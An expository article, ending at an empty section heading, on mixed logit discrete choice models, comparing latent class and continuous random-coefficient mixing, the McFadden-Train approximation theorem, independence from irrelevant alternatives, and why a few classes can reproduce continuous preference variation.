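# Discrete classes and continuous variation of preferences in mixed logit models

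## Logit models with one utility, several classes or a continuous spread of weights

Discrete choice models describe how choosers, such as people or households, pick one option from a finite set, such as ways of getting to work or brands of coffee. The best known is the logit model, which gives every chooser the same preference weights. These weights are coefficients that determine how much each attribute of an option, such as its price or travel time, adds to its utility. Observed choices often vary in ways that one set of weights cannot reproduce. A mixed logit model averages logit choice probabilities over a distribution of weights, and it often fits much better. It is called a latent class model if the distribution consists of a few separate types, and a random-coefficient model if the distribution is continuous.

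The better fit does not by itself show what the chooser is like. The types in a three-type model may correspond to three kinds of commuter, or they may divide a smooth range of commuters into three because the analyst specified three. When all the choices come from a single person or AI system, a stronger interpretation is that the types are subagents, parts of the system with stable preferences of their own. Judging any of these interpretations requires knowing the models' assumptions.

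### Random utility and the logit formula

In a random utility model each choice maximises a utility that varies at random across choosers or occasions. The utility of option i is a sum:

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

V(i) depends on the recorded attributes of the option, and ε(i) is a random term. Usually V(i) = β·x(i), the sum of the attributes in x(i), each multiplied by its weight in β.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes two accounts of where the randomness comes from. Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), the psychologists who built the early models, treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden explained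 the idea using a distribution of tastes, in which the attributes of the options, such as their costs, set a tipping point and people on either side of it choose differently. With one choice per person, the two accounts can predict exactly the same frequencies.

The logit model adds one assumption, that the random terms are independent draws from the same extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail to the right. The probability of choosing i then has a simple form:

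L(i; β) = exp(β·x(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·x(j))

Suppose a car trip takes 20 minutes and costs $6, while the bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2. Each minute has a weight of −0.1 and each dollar a weight of −0.25. The car's utility is then −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 and the bus's is −4 − 0.5 = −4.5. The exponentials of these utilities are about 0.030 and 0.011, so the model's probability of choosing the car is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.011), or about 0.73.

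Only differences in utility matter, since adding a constant to both options leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the utilities and the noise scale by the same number also leaves every probability unchanged, so the size of the weights is meaningful only relative to the size of the noise. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) works this out in detail. In the example, either doubling the noise or halving both weights would lower the car's probability to 0.62, and a minute would still be worth 40 cents. This matters when a model has more than one set of weights, because two types whose weights differ only by a common factor make the same trade-offs, but the type with the smaller weights chooses more erratically.

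### One formula, two kinds of mixing distribution

Mixed logit keeps the logit formula and averages it:

P(i) = ∫ L(i; β) dG(β)

G is the mixing distribution, the distribution of preference weights over which the model averages. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, allow G to be continuous, for example normal or lognormal, or to have finite support, meaning that all of its mass sits on a finite number of points. In the finite case the integral becomes a sum,

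P(i) = Σₖ πₖ L(i; βₖ)

where βₖ is the set of weights of class k and πₖ is that class's share. This is the latent class model. If G has a density g instead, the formula reads P(i) = ∫ L(i; β) g(β) dβ, and the model is a random-coefficient model. The logit formula inside is the same in both. (Many applied papers reserve the name "mixed logit" for the continuous form, which makes the two look like rival theories of choice.)

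Suppose half the commuters have the weights above and the other half care less about time and more about money, with weights of −0.05 per minute and −0.75 per dollar. Commuters in the second group take the car with probability 0.12, so the rate for the whole population is the average of 0.73 and 0.12, about 0.43. Averaging the weights first and then applying the logit formula gives 0.38, which is wrong because the population's rate is an average of probabilities. With a continuous G the integral usually has no closed form, so analysts draw many sets of weights from G, compute the logit probability for each and take the mean.

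McFadden and Train interpret the random weights in two ways. The weights may represent differences in taste within a population of logit choosers, or the mixed logit model may simply be a flexible approximation to the choice probabilities of some other random utility model. They also prove that, under mild conditions, such an approximation always exists, which is a reason not to assume the first interpretation by default.

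*A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Greene and Hensher, 2002) compares these models using a survey of 274 New Zealand drivers. Each driver chose 16 times among three hypothetical roads: one with two lanes, one with four lanes and no median, and one with four lanes and a wide grass median. The log-likelihood was −4095 for plain logit, −3595 for a mixed logit with continuously distributed weights on travel time, and −3533 for a model with three latent classes. Over the 4,384 choices, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the road a driver actually chose was 0.39 for plain logit, 0.44 for the mixed logit and 0.45 for the latent class model, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

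The continuous model achieved this with 7 free parameters, no more than plain logit, because Greene and Hensher tied the width of each distribution to its mean. The latent class model had 23. In one of its classes, about 27% of the sample, drivers would pay roughly 42 cents to cut the share of the trip spent with another vehicle close behind by one percentage point. In the largest class, about 41%, the figure is under 2 cents and statistically hard to distinguish from zero. This contrast is not evidence that drivers come in separate kinds, such as nervous and relaxed, because the continuous model let only the travel-time weights vary and so could not represent a spread in attitudes to tailgating.

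### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

One of the main reasons researchers moved beyond plain logit was a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. In the logit formula, the ratio of two probabilities is L(i; β)/L(j; β) = exp(V(i) − V(j)), so adding, removing or improving a third option cannot change the odds between i and j. This is convenient because an analyst can estimate weights from part of the menu, or predict demand for a new option from its attributes alone. But the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the property is implausible when some options closely resemble each other.

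In Bierlaire's version of the standard illustration, in *Nested logit models*, car and bus take equally long and each attracts half the commuters. If the buses then come in two colours, red and blue, but are otherwise alike, logit treats the colours as separate options with equal utility and gives the car and each colour of bus a probability of one third. The car therefore loses a third of its drivers merely because the buses differ in colour. One would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the rest.

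Mixing fixes most of this problem. Suppose half the commuters are car people, for whom the car's utility exceeds the bus's by 3, and the other half are bus people, for whom it is lower by 3. Car people drive with probability 0.95 and bus people with probability 0.05, so the car's overall share is again one half. When the red bus is added, the car's share falls to 0.91 among car people and 0.02 among bus people, for an average of 0.47. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus stay the same within each class, but in the whole population they rise from 1 to about 1.75, because nearly all of the red bus's riders previously took the blue bus. Betancourt notes that averages of choice probabilities typically do not satisfy the independence property, even when each of the averaged probabilities does.

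A continuous spread of weights can also violate the independence property. If the utility gap between car and bus follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, adding a second, identical bus lowers the car's share from 0.50 to about 0.42, and a wider spread would keep it closer to one half. A violation is therefore evidence against a single set of weights with independent noise, but it is little evidence of whether the weights come in classes.

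A failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives does not establish that the weights vary. The nested logit model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes among McFadden's contributions, keeps one set of weights and allows the random terms of similar options to be correlated. It can account for the two-bus example even if all commuters have the same tastes. Betancourt notes that detecting a failure requires choices from more than one menu, because the property concerns what happens when the menu changes.

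### Weights kept over several choices and weights drawn afresh

So far each commuter has chosen once. With repeated choices, we must also assume how long a set of weights lasts. The unit is whatever keeps one set of weights over several choices, which may be a person, a session or a conversation. Data that record which choices came from the same unit are called panel data.

If a unit keeps its weights, one draws β once and then multiplies the logit probabilities of its choices i₁, …, i_T. The probability of the whole sequence is an average of products:

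P(i₁, …, i_T) = ∫ L(i₁; β) × … × L(i_T; β) dG(β)

If the weights are new at every choice, the order of the two operations reverses and the probability is a product of averages:

P(i₁, …, i_T) = [∫ L(i₁; β) dG(β)] × … × [∫ L(i_T; β) dG(β)]

Whether people keep their weights or draw new ones for each choice does not affect the probability of a single choice, but it can greatly affect the probability of a pair of choices. In the example of car people and bus people, before the red bus is added, if commuters keep their weights, the probability that one of them drives on both of two days is the average of 0.953² and 0.047², or about 0.455. If each commuter instead becomes a car person or a bus person at random every morning, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The car's share on each day is one half in both cases, so an analyst who saw only daily totals could not tell them apart.

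In *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019) describe the average of products as standard practice, following a 1998 paper by David Revelt and Kenneth Train. They note that it assumes each individual's tastes are stable. Psychologists and marketing researchers have proposed instead that people construct preferences when they choose, or discover them through experience. Krueger and colleagues' model allows tastes to vary both between people and between one person's choices. Person n has central weights μₙ, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ_B across people. On occasion t, the person acts on weights βₙₜ, drawn from a normal distribution around μₙ with covariance Σ_W. Setting Σ_W to zero gives the standard model, in which weights differ between people but stay fixed for each person. If Σ_B is zero instead, everyone has the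 same central weights and only the variation between occasions remains.

The latent class version of the panel formula replaces the integral with a sum over classes. Greene and Hensher used it for their 274 drivers, assuming that a driver's 16 choices are independent once the class is given. They say this assumption may be strong for a survey that asks the same respondent a run of similar questions. Bayes' theorem can then be used to estimate which class a unit belongs to. In the commuting example, somebody who drove on one day is a car person with probability 0.95, and somebody who drove on two days is one with probability above 0.99. The calculation assumes that there are exactly two classes, so these high probabilities are not evidence for that assumption.

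### Where the two forms came from

McFadden and Train credit the mixed logit model to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar. Boyd and Mellman studied the effect of fuel economy standards on the American car market. The 1980 papers let the weights vary across the population. Some economists had already done mathematically much the same thing by averaging logit probabilities over a population in which the attributes vary. Vij and Krueger (2017) write in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* that early applications made only one or two weights random until faster computers and better simulation methods made larger models practical.

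A continuous distribution can describe varied preferences with few parameters. A normal distribution needs only two to describe the whole population's weights on price, and it often fits very well. However, the researcher has to choose the distribution's shape in advance. A normal distribution is symmetric, has one peak and extends to both sides of zero, so a normally distributed price weight implies that some buyers prefer to pay more. A lognormal distribution gives every buyer's weight the same sign but has a thick tail.

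Latent class logit came from marketing, where analysts wanted the segments themselves because a firm can act on them, for instance by aiming a discount at one. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, divided the buyers in one product category into segments that differed in brand preference and price sensitivity, and used the result to study competition between national brands and private labels. Greene and Hensher later recommended the same form to transport researchers because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of preferences.

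That freedom is limited in practice because every additional class adds a full set of weights to estimate, and the fitting procedure can settle on a different answer depending on where it starts. Vij and Krueger report that most applications stop at three or four classes, and that the largest number of freely placed classes they knew of was thirty. Analysts usually choose the number of classes by weighing statistical fit against whether the classes make sense as descriptions of people, so a published set of classes has often been chosen partly because it is easy to interpret.

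## The theorem that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model

McFadden and Train proved that for nearly every random utility model, some mixed logit gives almost the same choice probabilities, as long as the analyst may add terms such as squares and products of the attributes. The theorem covers models without logit noise and models in which utility is not a weighted sum of attributes. So a sufficiently flexible mixed logit can fit the choices of almost any population that maximises utility.

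### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose that a chooser's utility for an option is U(z, s, ξ, τ). The recorded attributes of the option are z, and s stands for the recorded characteristics of the chooser, such as income. The other two terms are random. ξ stands for features of the option that the analyst did not record, and τ for unrecorded features of the chooser that affect tastes. McFadden and Train make four main assumptions:

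- The possible values of z and s form compact sets, which means closed and bounded ones. Prices, for example, must stay between fixed limits.
- Utility is a bounded, continuous function, and the distributions of the unrecorded features also change continuously. Two cars with nearly the same recorded attributes therefore have nearly the same distribution of unrecorded ones.
- Ties between options have probability zero.
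- There is a maximum menu size, and the options on a menu are distinct. They cannot come arbitrarily close to being identical.

They also assume that tastes exist before the menu does, so the distribution of τ cannot depend on which options are on offer.

For any tolerance δ > 0, the theorem guarantees a finite list of continuous functions x(z, s) and a mixing distribution G such that the mixed logit probability is within δ of the true one for every option, every menu and every kind of chooser. The weights in β multiply the functions in x, which need not be the recorded attributes. For a car with price p and range r, the list might contain p, r, p², pr and many higher-order terms. Much of the theorem's power comes from the freedom to choose these functions, and applied models often lack that freedom.

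### How the proof works

Lu and Saito (2022), in *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models*, give a short proof that shows the main idea. Suppose each chooser has a definite utility u for every option and simply takes the best one, and let μ be the distribution of these utilities across choosers. Multiply everybody's utilities by a number n, put them into the logit formula, and average over the same distribution:

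Pₙ(i) = ∫ exp(n·u(i)) / Σⱼ exp(n·u(j)) dμ(u)

As n grows, each chooser's logit probability for their favourite option approaches 1 and their probabilities for the other options approach 0. The average therefore approaches the share of choosers whose favourite is i, which is the probability we wanted to approximate.

Suppose 60% of commuters prefer the car to the bus by 0.5 units of utility and 40% prefer the bus by the same amount. The car's true share is 0.60. The mixed logit gives 0.52 with n = 1, 0.58 with n = 4 and 0.599 with n = 10. The approximation works because the mixing distribution reproduces the variation in the original model, while the logit noise becomes negligible as n grows.

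This leaves a gap, because the utilities in μ can be any continuous functions, whereas a mixed logit with a finite list of attributes needs utility to be a weighted sum of those attributes. McFadden and Train fill the gap with a four-step proof that controls the error on all menus at once.

1. Since ties have probability zero, the utility gap between two options almost always exceeds some small margin. Compactness means that one margin, 3/k, works for every pair of options and every kind of chooser, if k is large enough.
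2. By a classical theorem of Weierstrass, some polynomial stays within 1/k of the true utility everywhere. Replacing the true utility with the polynomial changes a gap by at most 2/k. A gap of 3/k or more therefore keeps its sign and is still at least 1/k.
3. Add independent extreme-value noise, divided by k², to the polynomial. To reverse a gap of 1/k, two draws of the undivided noise would have to differ by more than k in the wrong direction. The probability of this is 1/(1 + exp(k)), or about 0.00005 for k = 10.
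4. Each term of the polynomial is a recorded part times a random part. For example, 3p²τ is p² times 3τ. Collect the recorded parts in x and the random parts in β. With the random parts held fixed, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula, and averaging over the random parts gives a mixed logit.

The result depends little on the extreme-value distribution. McFadden and Train point out that normal noise would also work, and that they use extreme-value noise because it makes the computation easier. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the choosers' own noise has the logit form. The weights also need not be preferences in any ordinary sense. The construction may produce a random weight on the square of a car's price times its range, a quantity nobody need care about, and G is then only an approximating device.

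### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not specify how many terms or what kind of mixing distribution a good approximation needs. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which fairly simple specifications, including latent class models with few classes, captured complicated patterns. These results are encouraging, but they do not provide a bound that an analyst could apply to a new problem.

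The approximating model may also not be identified, so different mixing distributions may fit equally well. McFadden and Train found a similar problem in survey data on 4,654 people, each of whom chose among six vehicles, some of them electric or running on natural gas. Plain logit had a log-likelihood of −7,392, and letting six of the weights vary at random raised it to −7,359. But several other combinations of random weights fitted as well or slightly better, and some of these included weights that the six-weight model had kept fixed. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of recovering unobserved utility from discrete choices, and possibly to omitted variables. In an earlier version with four random weights, the estimated spreads were so large that McFadden and Train suspected the model was capturing correlations between unrecorded features of the vehicles as well as differences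 in taste.

The estimated weights may also grow without bound. In the commuting example, n = 10 does better than n = 4, n = 20 does better still, and no finite n is best. McFadden and Train say this is rarely a problem in practice. It arises when the specification of utility is exactly right and the choosers have no extreme-value noise. A real specification nearly always misses something, so the estimates settle at a finite scale.

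Lu and Saito emphasize this limit more. They note that if the weights must stay within fixed bounds, the approximation fails in general. They also show that the speed of convergence depends on the menu. With n = 10, a chooser who prefers one option by 0.5 picks it with probability 0.993, but one who prefers it by 0.05 picks it with probability only 0.62. No single n is large enough for all menus, because some contain options that are even closer in utility. McFadden and Train get a single error bound for all menus only because they exclude arbitrarily similar options.

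### A fixed set of options with few attributes

Many applied models use the attributes as recorded, without squares or products. I will call these linear mixed logits.

In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) work out exactly when such a model can match every random utility model on a fixed, finite set of options. On a finite set, a random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings of the options. Three options have 6 possible rankings and four have 24.

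A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a phone company sells plans for $10, $20 and $30, and price is the only recorded attribute. A linear utility ranks the plans either from cheapest to dearest or from dearest to cheapest, so the $20 plan never comes first. Its logit probability is

1 / (exp(−10β) + 1 + exp(10β))

which is at most one third for every β. An average of numbers no greater than one third is also no greater than one third. If half the customers choose the $20 plan, then no mixing distribution can reproduce that share, whether it has two classes, fifty classes or a continuous spread. Adding the square of price solves the problem, because utility can then peak at $20.

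Chang and colleagues show that linear mixed logits can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely, on all menus at once, if the attribute vectors of the options are affinely independent. This means that no vector equals a weighted sum of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add up to one. Three options satisfy this condition if their vectors do not lie on a line, and four if their vectors do not lie in a plane. If the condition fails, there are random utility models that no linear mixed logit can approximate arbitrarily closely. The result requires the menus of interest to include every pair and every triple of options, and it holds for logit noise, normal noise and many other kinds.

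With J options and K attributes, the condition always fails if K is less than J − 1. If K is at least J − 1, it holds generically, meaning that a tiny change in the attributes removes any exception. The condition will usually fail for choices among dozens of cars, hospitals or restaurants described by a handful of attributes.

Analysts often add a constant to the utility of each option to represent its unrecorded qualities. On a single menu, plain logit reproduces any shares exactly, without mixing, if each constant equals the logarithm of the option's share. Across several menus, the constants may not be enough. Suppose half the phone customers rank the plans $20, $10, $30, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Give the two halves price weights β and β′, and let them share the same constants. The first half prefers $20 to $10 and the second half prefers $10 to $20. Subtracting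 the second half's utility difference between these plans from the first half's removes the constants and leaves (β − β′)(20 − 10) > 0, so β must be larger than β′. The same subtraction for $10 and $30 gives (β − β′)(10 − 30) > 0, so β must also be smaller than β′, which is a contradiction. Chang and colleagues prove that more elaborate mixing distributions do not remove this limitation.

To see how large the errors can be, Chang and colleagues used data on the sales of 15 DVDs. They took the four most expensive and described each by only two attributes, its price per disc and its number of helpful review votes, although four options need three. For each of the 24 rankings of the four DVDs, they computed how closely a linear mixed logit without constants could match a population in which everyone has that ranking. The model could match 12 of the rankings, but for the other 12 the smallest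 errors they found were between 0.39 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is about 1.41. Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes brought the error to zero for all 24.

Constants reduced the errors but did not remove them. For populations split evenly between one of the 12 difficult rankings and its reverse, the better of two fitting methods left errors between 0.19 and 0.27. These populations are hypothetical, so the calculation shows the errors the model would make if actual DVD buyers had the difficult rankings, not whether they have them.

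The same restriction affects predictions of what people buy when a product disappears. Without constants, no linear mixed logit can predict that more than about 11% of customers will move from DVD 2 to DVD 4 when DVD 2 is withdrawn, or that more than about 14% will move from DVD 1 to DVD 3 when DVD 1 is withdrawn. Chang and colleagues imagine a shop in which option 4 is to buy nothing and product 3 earns the most profit. A quarter of customers want product 2 and would buy nothing if it were gone. Another quarter want product 1 and would buy product 3 if it were gone. The shop should drop product 1, but a manager relying on the linear model may drop product 2 and lose a quarter of the customers.

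The number of terms needed grows with the number of options. Two attributes, their squares and their product give five terms, which is enough for six options. Ten options need nine terms, so cubic terms must be added too. Chang and colleagues warn against adding terms carelessly, because a model with more weights to estimate may predict worse from limited data.

### Polynomial degree and similar options

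Lu and Saito obtain a related result for attributes that vary continuously. They study pure characteristics models, in which utility is a continuous function of the attributes, with no separate noise term for each option. They call a model "degree d" if its utilities are polynomials of degree at most d, so a model with linear utilities is degree 1. Mixed logits of degree d can approximate a pure characteristics model if and only if that model is also degree d.

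Only the ranking that a utility produces matters here. The cube of a linear utility contains third-order terms but ranks options in the same way as the linear utility, so a linear mixed logit can approximate the resulting choices. But if choosers prefer a middle value of an attribute to higher or lower ones, adding classes or widening the spread of weights in a linear mixed logit cannot make up for the missing squared term.

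Even a mixed logit of the right degree behaves differently from the model it approximates when two options are very similar. In the earlier example of car people and bus people, adding a second, identical bus lowered the car's share from 0.50 to 0.47. If the utility gaps were 6 instead of 3, the share would fall only to 0.498. Lu and Saito prove that the car loses some share in every mixed logit, because the duplicate bus adds a positive term to the denominator of the logit formula for every set of weights. In a pure characteristics model, the loss vanishes as the two buses become identical.

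A related problem appears in Hotelling's model of competition between sellers. Suppose customers are spread evenly along a beach, prices are equal, and everyone buys from the nearer of two sellers. The first seller stands at the left end. If the second stands at the right end, each gets half the customers. If the second moves to the middle, the first seller's share falls to a quarter, and it falls towards zero as the second comes right up beside the first. In any mixed logit, the first seller's share must instead approach one half, because the two options become equally attractive under every set of weights. A mixed logit that reproduces the quarter share must therefore predict that the first seller gains customers as the second moves closer still.

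Lu and Saito show that every mixed logit has violations of this kind unless it makes all options on every menu equally likely. In a simulated example, the violations affected up to 20% of menus. They become less important as the approximation improves, but any model estimated in practice will still have some. A good fit to existing products therefore gives weaker support to predictions about a new product that closely resembles one of them.

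### Separable decisions and linear utility

Since a linear mixed logit cannot approximate everything, using one needs some other justification. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, offer one based on how people treat unrelated decisions. Their example is a rideshare driver choosing which trips to accept. Each trip has an outcome made up of quantities that add across trips, such as revenue, time and fuel. They impose three conditions on the choice probabilities:

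- **Monotonicity:** if one option is at least as good as another in every respect, the driver is at least as likely to choose it.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the outcomes produce small changes in the probabilities.
- **Independence of irrelevant decisions:** if two decisions have outcomes that simply add, the probabilities for the first decision are the same whether the analyst models it alone or together with the second.

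Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that linear mixed logits are the only choice rules that satisfy all three conditions. They call these rules "random coefficients logit", but the mixing distribution may be discrete or continuous. The conditions are stronger than they look. If three options pay 0, 2 and 7, and people choose the worst one 5% of the time, monotonicity alone implies that they choose the best one at least 47.5% of the time. Adding the condition on irrelevant decisions raises that minimum to 83.8%.

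The third condition allows the two decisions to be correlated. For example, a driver who prefers a short trip in the morning may also prefer one in the afternoon. If we instead require the two choices to be statistically independent, only plain logit with a single set of weights remains. Within this framework, then, correlation between separable decisions means that the weights vary. We cannot tell from the correlation why they vary. Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that the variation may reflect differences between people or changes in one person's internal state.

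The third condition is reasonable in some cases, but it can fail if an extra dollar matters less to a driver who has already earned a lot, because the driver then no longer treats the two trips as separate decisions. Squared terms in utility represent this kind of dependence, so the same terms that let mixed logit approximate any random utility model also break separability.

### Decoy effects

Mixed logit models cannot produce some choice patterns if each option's utility stays the same from menu to menu. In any random utility model, adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing option. Anyone who picks B from a menu of A, B and C prefers B to A, and so would also pick B from A and B alone. In the mixed logit formula, adding C enlarges the denominator for every β, which lowers each logit probability of B and therefore their average.

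A decoy effect breaks this rule. Suppose 40% of a shop's customers choose a $30 wine over a $12 one. The shop then adds a worse wine at $35, which nobody buys, and the $30 wine's share rises to 55%. No mixing distribution can reproduce both shares, even if the model includes squares and products of the attributes. If the two menus are weighted equally, the best-fitting mixed logit predicts a share of about 47.5% on both.

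This conclusion requires fixed utilities and the same distribution of weights for both menus. McFadden and Train contrast mixed logit with "mother logit", in which an option's utility may depend on the attributes of everything else on the menu, and which can approximate choice probabilities that no random utility model produces. Chang and colleagues show that if the constants may change freely from menu to menu, mixed logit can also approximate any choice behaviour, even with a single set of weights. An analyst could fit the wine example by adding a variable for whether the menu contains a clearly inferior wine, but a good fit would then no longer be evidence for random utility.

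### What a good fit rules out

What a good fit rules out depends on the menus and on the model's restrictions. A good fit on one menu rules out nothing if the model has a constant for each option. A good fit on many menus, from a model with fixed utilities and enough attribute terms, rules out large decoy effects and other clear departures from random utility. A good fit from a more restricted model rules out more. For example, if a linear mixed logit without constants predicted choices accurately on every menu drawn from the four DVDs, we could conclude that few buyers would switch from DVD 2 to DVD 4 when DVD 2 sold out.

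These results do not show whether the mixing distribution is discrete or continuous. The approximation proof copies whatever distribution generated the choices, and the separability theorem allows either form. A good fit may not even show that weights vary. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) simulated a sample of 50,000 with noise that mixed the usual extreme-value distribution with its mirror image, whose longer tail is on the left. Fitting a mixed logit with normally distributed weights could make this variation in the noise look like variation in taste, especially on large menus. The fitted model also did not reliably recover the average weights.

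Conversely, plain logit may seem adequate when the population contains separate classes. McFadden and Train simulated samples of 1,000 choices among three options that differed in two attributes. Half the choosers had weights of 2 and 0 on the two attributes, and the other half had weights of 0 and 2. A test for mixing at the 5% significance level detected the variation in only about 40% of samples. In another simulation, the weight on one attribute was −0.5 for half the choosers and 1.5 for the rest. The test detected this variation in 8% of samples, barely above the 5% expected if tastes did not vary. McFadden and Train explain that this pattern of tastes is difficult to distinguish from additional extreme-value noise.

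## How a few classes reproduce a continuous spread

When preference weights vary continuously across a population, a latent class model with a few classes can still predict the population's choices very accurately, and sometimes exactly. Choice probabilities are averages over the mixing distribution G, and any data set contains only a limited number of them, so a distribution with a few points can have the same averages as a continuous one.

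### A limited number of menus

Suppose that commuters choose between car and bus in 30 situations. The two always cost the same, and the car saves a different whole number of minutes, from 1 to 30, in each situation. The weight on each minute of travel, which was −0.1 in an earlier example, is now spread evenly across commuters from −0.2 to 0. Each weight gives 30 probabilities of driving, which we can treat as a point in 30-dimensional space. As the weight changes, the point traces a curve. The probabilities for the whole population are an average of points on this curve.

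The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the curve. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is an average of at most d + 1 points of that set. In a plane, for example, every point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. To prove the theorem, suppose an average uses more than d + 1 points. It is then possible to shift shares between the points without changing the average. Continuing the shift in the same direction eventually brings some share to zero, and that point can be dropped. Repeating this leaves only d + 1 points. So some latent class model with at most 31 classes gives exactly the same 30 probabilities as the continuous distribution of commuters.

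Saito (2018), in *Axiomatization of the Mixed Logit Model*, proves that a finite number of classes can reproduce any mixed logit on a finite set of options. Logit probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so the set of logit points lacks some of its edges. The proof therefore has to show that an average over a continuous G cannot land on a missing edge. If the average lies on an edge, G must put all its mass on logit points on that edge. The edge has fewer dimensions than the whole set, so the argument can be repeated there. This reasoning fails with infinitely many dimensions, and Saito gives a counterexample.

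Saito also strengthens McFadden and Train's approximation theorem for finite sets of options. If utility includes enough polynomial terms, a finite number of logit classes can exactly match any random utility model in which every ranking of the options has positive probability.

The number of classes needed is at most one more than the number of free probabilities. A menu with J options has J − 1 free probabilities, because the probabilities add up to one. Four options form six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, which gives 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 free probabilities, so 18 classes are enough. If a unit keeps its weights over several choices, the count must include every possible sequence of choices. Greene and Hensher's drivers each chose 16 times among three roads, so even a single set of 16 menus has 3¹⁶ possible sequences, and the bound is about 43 million classes.

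In practice far fewer classes are enough. Carathéodory's theorem applies to any set of points, so it does not use the smoothness of the logit formula. In the commuting example, two classes of equal size with weights of −0.042 and −0.158 match all 30 probabilities to within 0.002. When the car saves 20 minutes, for instance, the continuous model predicts that 83.1% of commuters drive and the two-class model predicts 82.9%. Even with 35,000 choices in that situation, the difference would be only about one standard error.

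An argument in Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, helps explain why a few classes can reproduce a continuous spread. For binary choices, they approximate the logistic curve by a polynomial. If the weights and attributes stay within fixed limits, the degree needed to keep the error below ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), apart from a constant. The average of a polynomial over G depends only on the moments of G (the averages of β, β² and so on) up to the polynomial's degree. A latent class model that matches these moments therefore gives nearly the same probabilities on every menu, however many menus there are.

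### Repeated choices and moments

Moments also limit what we can learn by asking the same unit the same question again. Suppose each unit has its own probability p of choosing A over B and keeps it for T choices. In logit terms, p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), where β is the unit's utility for A minus its utility for B. The share of units that choose A exactly k times is

P(k) = C(T, k) × E[pᵏ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ᵏ]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k choices of A among T choices, and E is the average over units. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of p no higher than pᵀ, so the frequencies depend on G only through the T moments E[p], E[p²], …, E[pᵀ]. Two distributions with the same values of these moments predict the same data, even for an unlimited number of units.

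Suppose p is uniform between 0 and 1 in one population, so β has a standard logistic distribution, which is continuous with a single peak at zero. A second population has two equal classes, one with p = 0.211 (β = −1.317) and the other with p = 0.789 (β = 1.317). In both populations, the first three moments of p are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If each unit chooses three times, a quarter of the units in each population never choose A, a quarter choose it once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times, so the populations could not be distinguished with any amount of such data.

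The fourth moment is 0.200 for the uniform distribution but 0.194 for the two classes. If each unit makes four choices, the predicted shares are as follows.

| Times A is chosen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform p | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Two equal classes | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.194 |

If the uniform model is true, its log-likelihood exceeds that of the two-class model by an average of about 0.0056 nats per unit (a nat measures log-likelihood in natural logarithms). It takes about 900 units, or 3,600 choices, for the expected difference to reach 5 nats, which makes the data about 150 times as probable under the uniform model. This calculation slightly favours the uniform model because it holds the two classes fixed. Re-estimating them to fit all four choices would reduce the gap to 0.0053 nats per unit.

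Adding a third class removes the gap for up to five choices per unit. With 5/18 of the units at p = 0.113, 8/18 at 0.5 and 5/18 at 0.887, the classes match the first five moments of the uniform distribution and so give identical frequencies. With six choices, the gap is about 0.0004 nats per unit, so a lead of 5 nats requires about 12,000 units.

In general, K classes can match the first 2K − 1 moments of any distribution that has at least K points, because a model with K classes has K probabilities and K − 1 free shares to adjust. For T repeats of one binary choice, (T + 1)/2 classes, rounded up, are therefore enough. With 16 repeats this means 9 classes, compared with 17 from Carathéodory's theorem. Gaussian quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points, uses the same moment-matching rule.

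A model with very few classes fails once each unit has made many choices. With 20 choices per unit, the uniform model predicts that 4.8% of units choose A exactly ten times, while the two-class model predicts 0.3%. An analyst who saw many units near the middle would therefore reject the two-class model, but could not reject a model with eleven classes.

Lindsay, Clogg and Grego proved a related theorem in 1991 about the Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse tests. A person with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(bⱼ − θ)), where bⱼ is the question's difficulty. If ability varies across people, this is a mixed logit with one random weight. Even though the questions differ in difficulty, the data contain little information about the distribution of ability, because among people with the same number of correct answers, the probability of any pattern of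 answers depends on the difficulties and not on ability. All the information about ability is therefore in the total scores, and a test with T questions has only T free score frequencies.

Lindsay, Clogg and Grego compared a latent class version of the model with conditional likelihood, which estimates the difficulty of each question without assuming anything about the distribution of ability. They showed that for a test with T questions and at least (T + 1)/2 classes, the probability that the two methods give the same difficulty estimates approaches one as the sample grows. Six classes are therefore enough for a test with ten questions, and a psychologist can use them without believing that people have only six levels of ability.

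Questions that vary more than this, such as choices with widely varying prices and travel times, can reveal more about G.

### Why the best-fitting distribution is discrete

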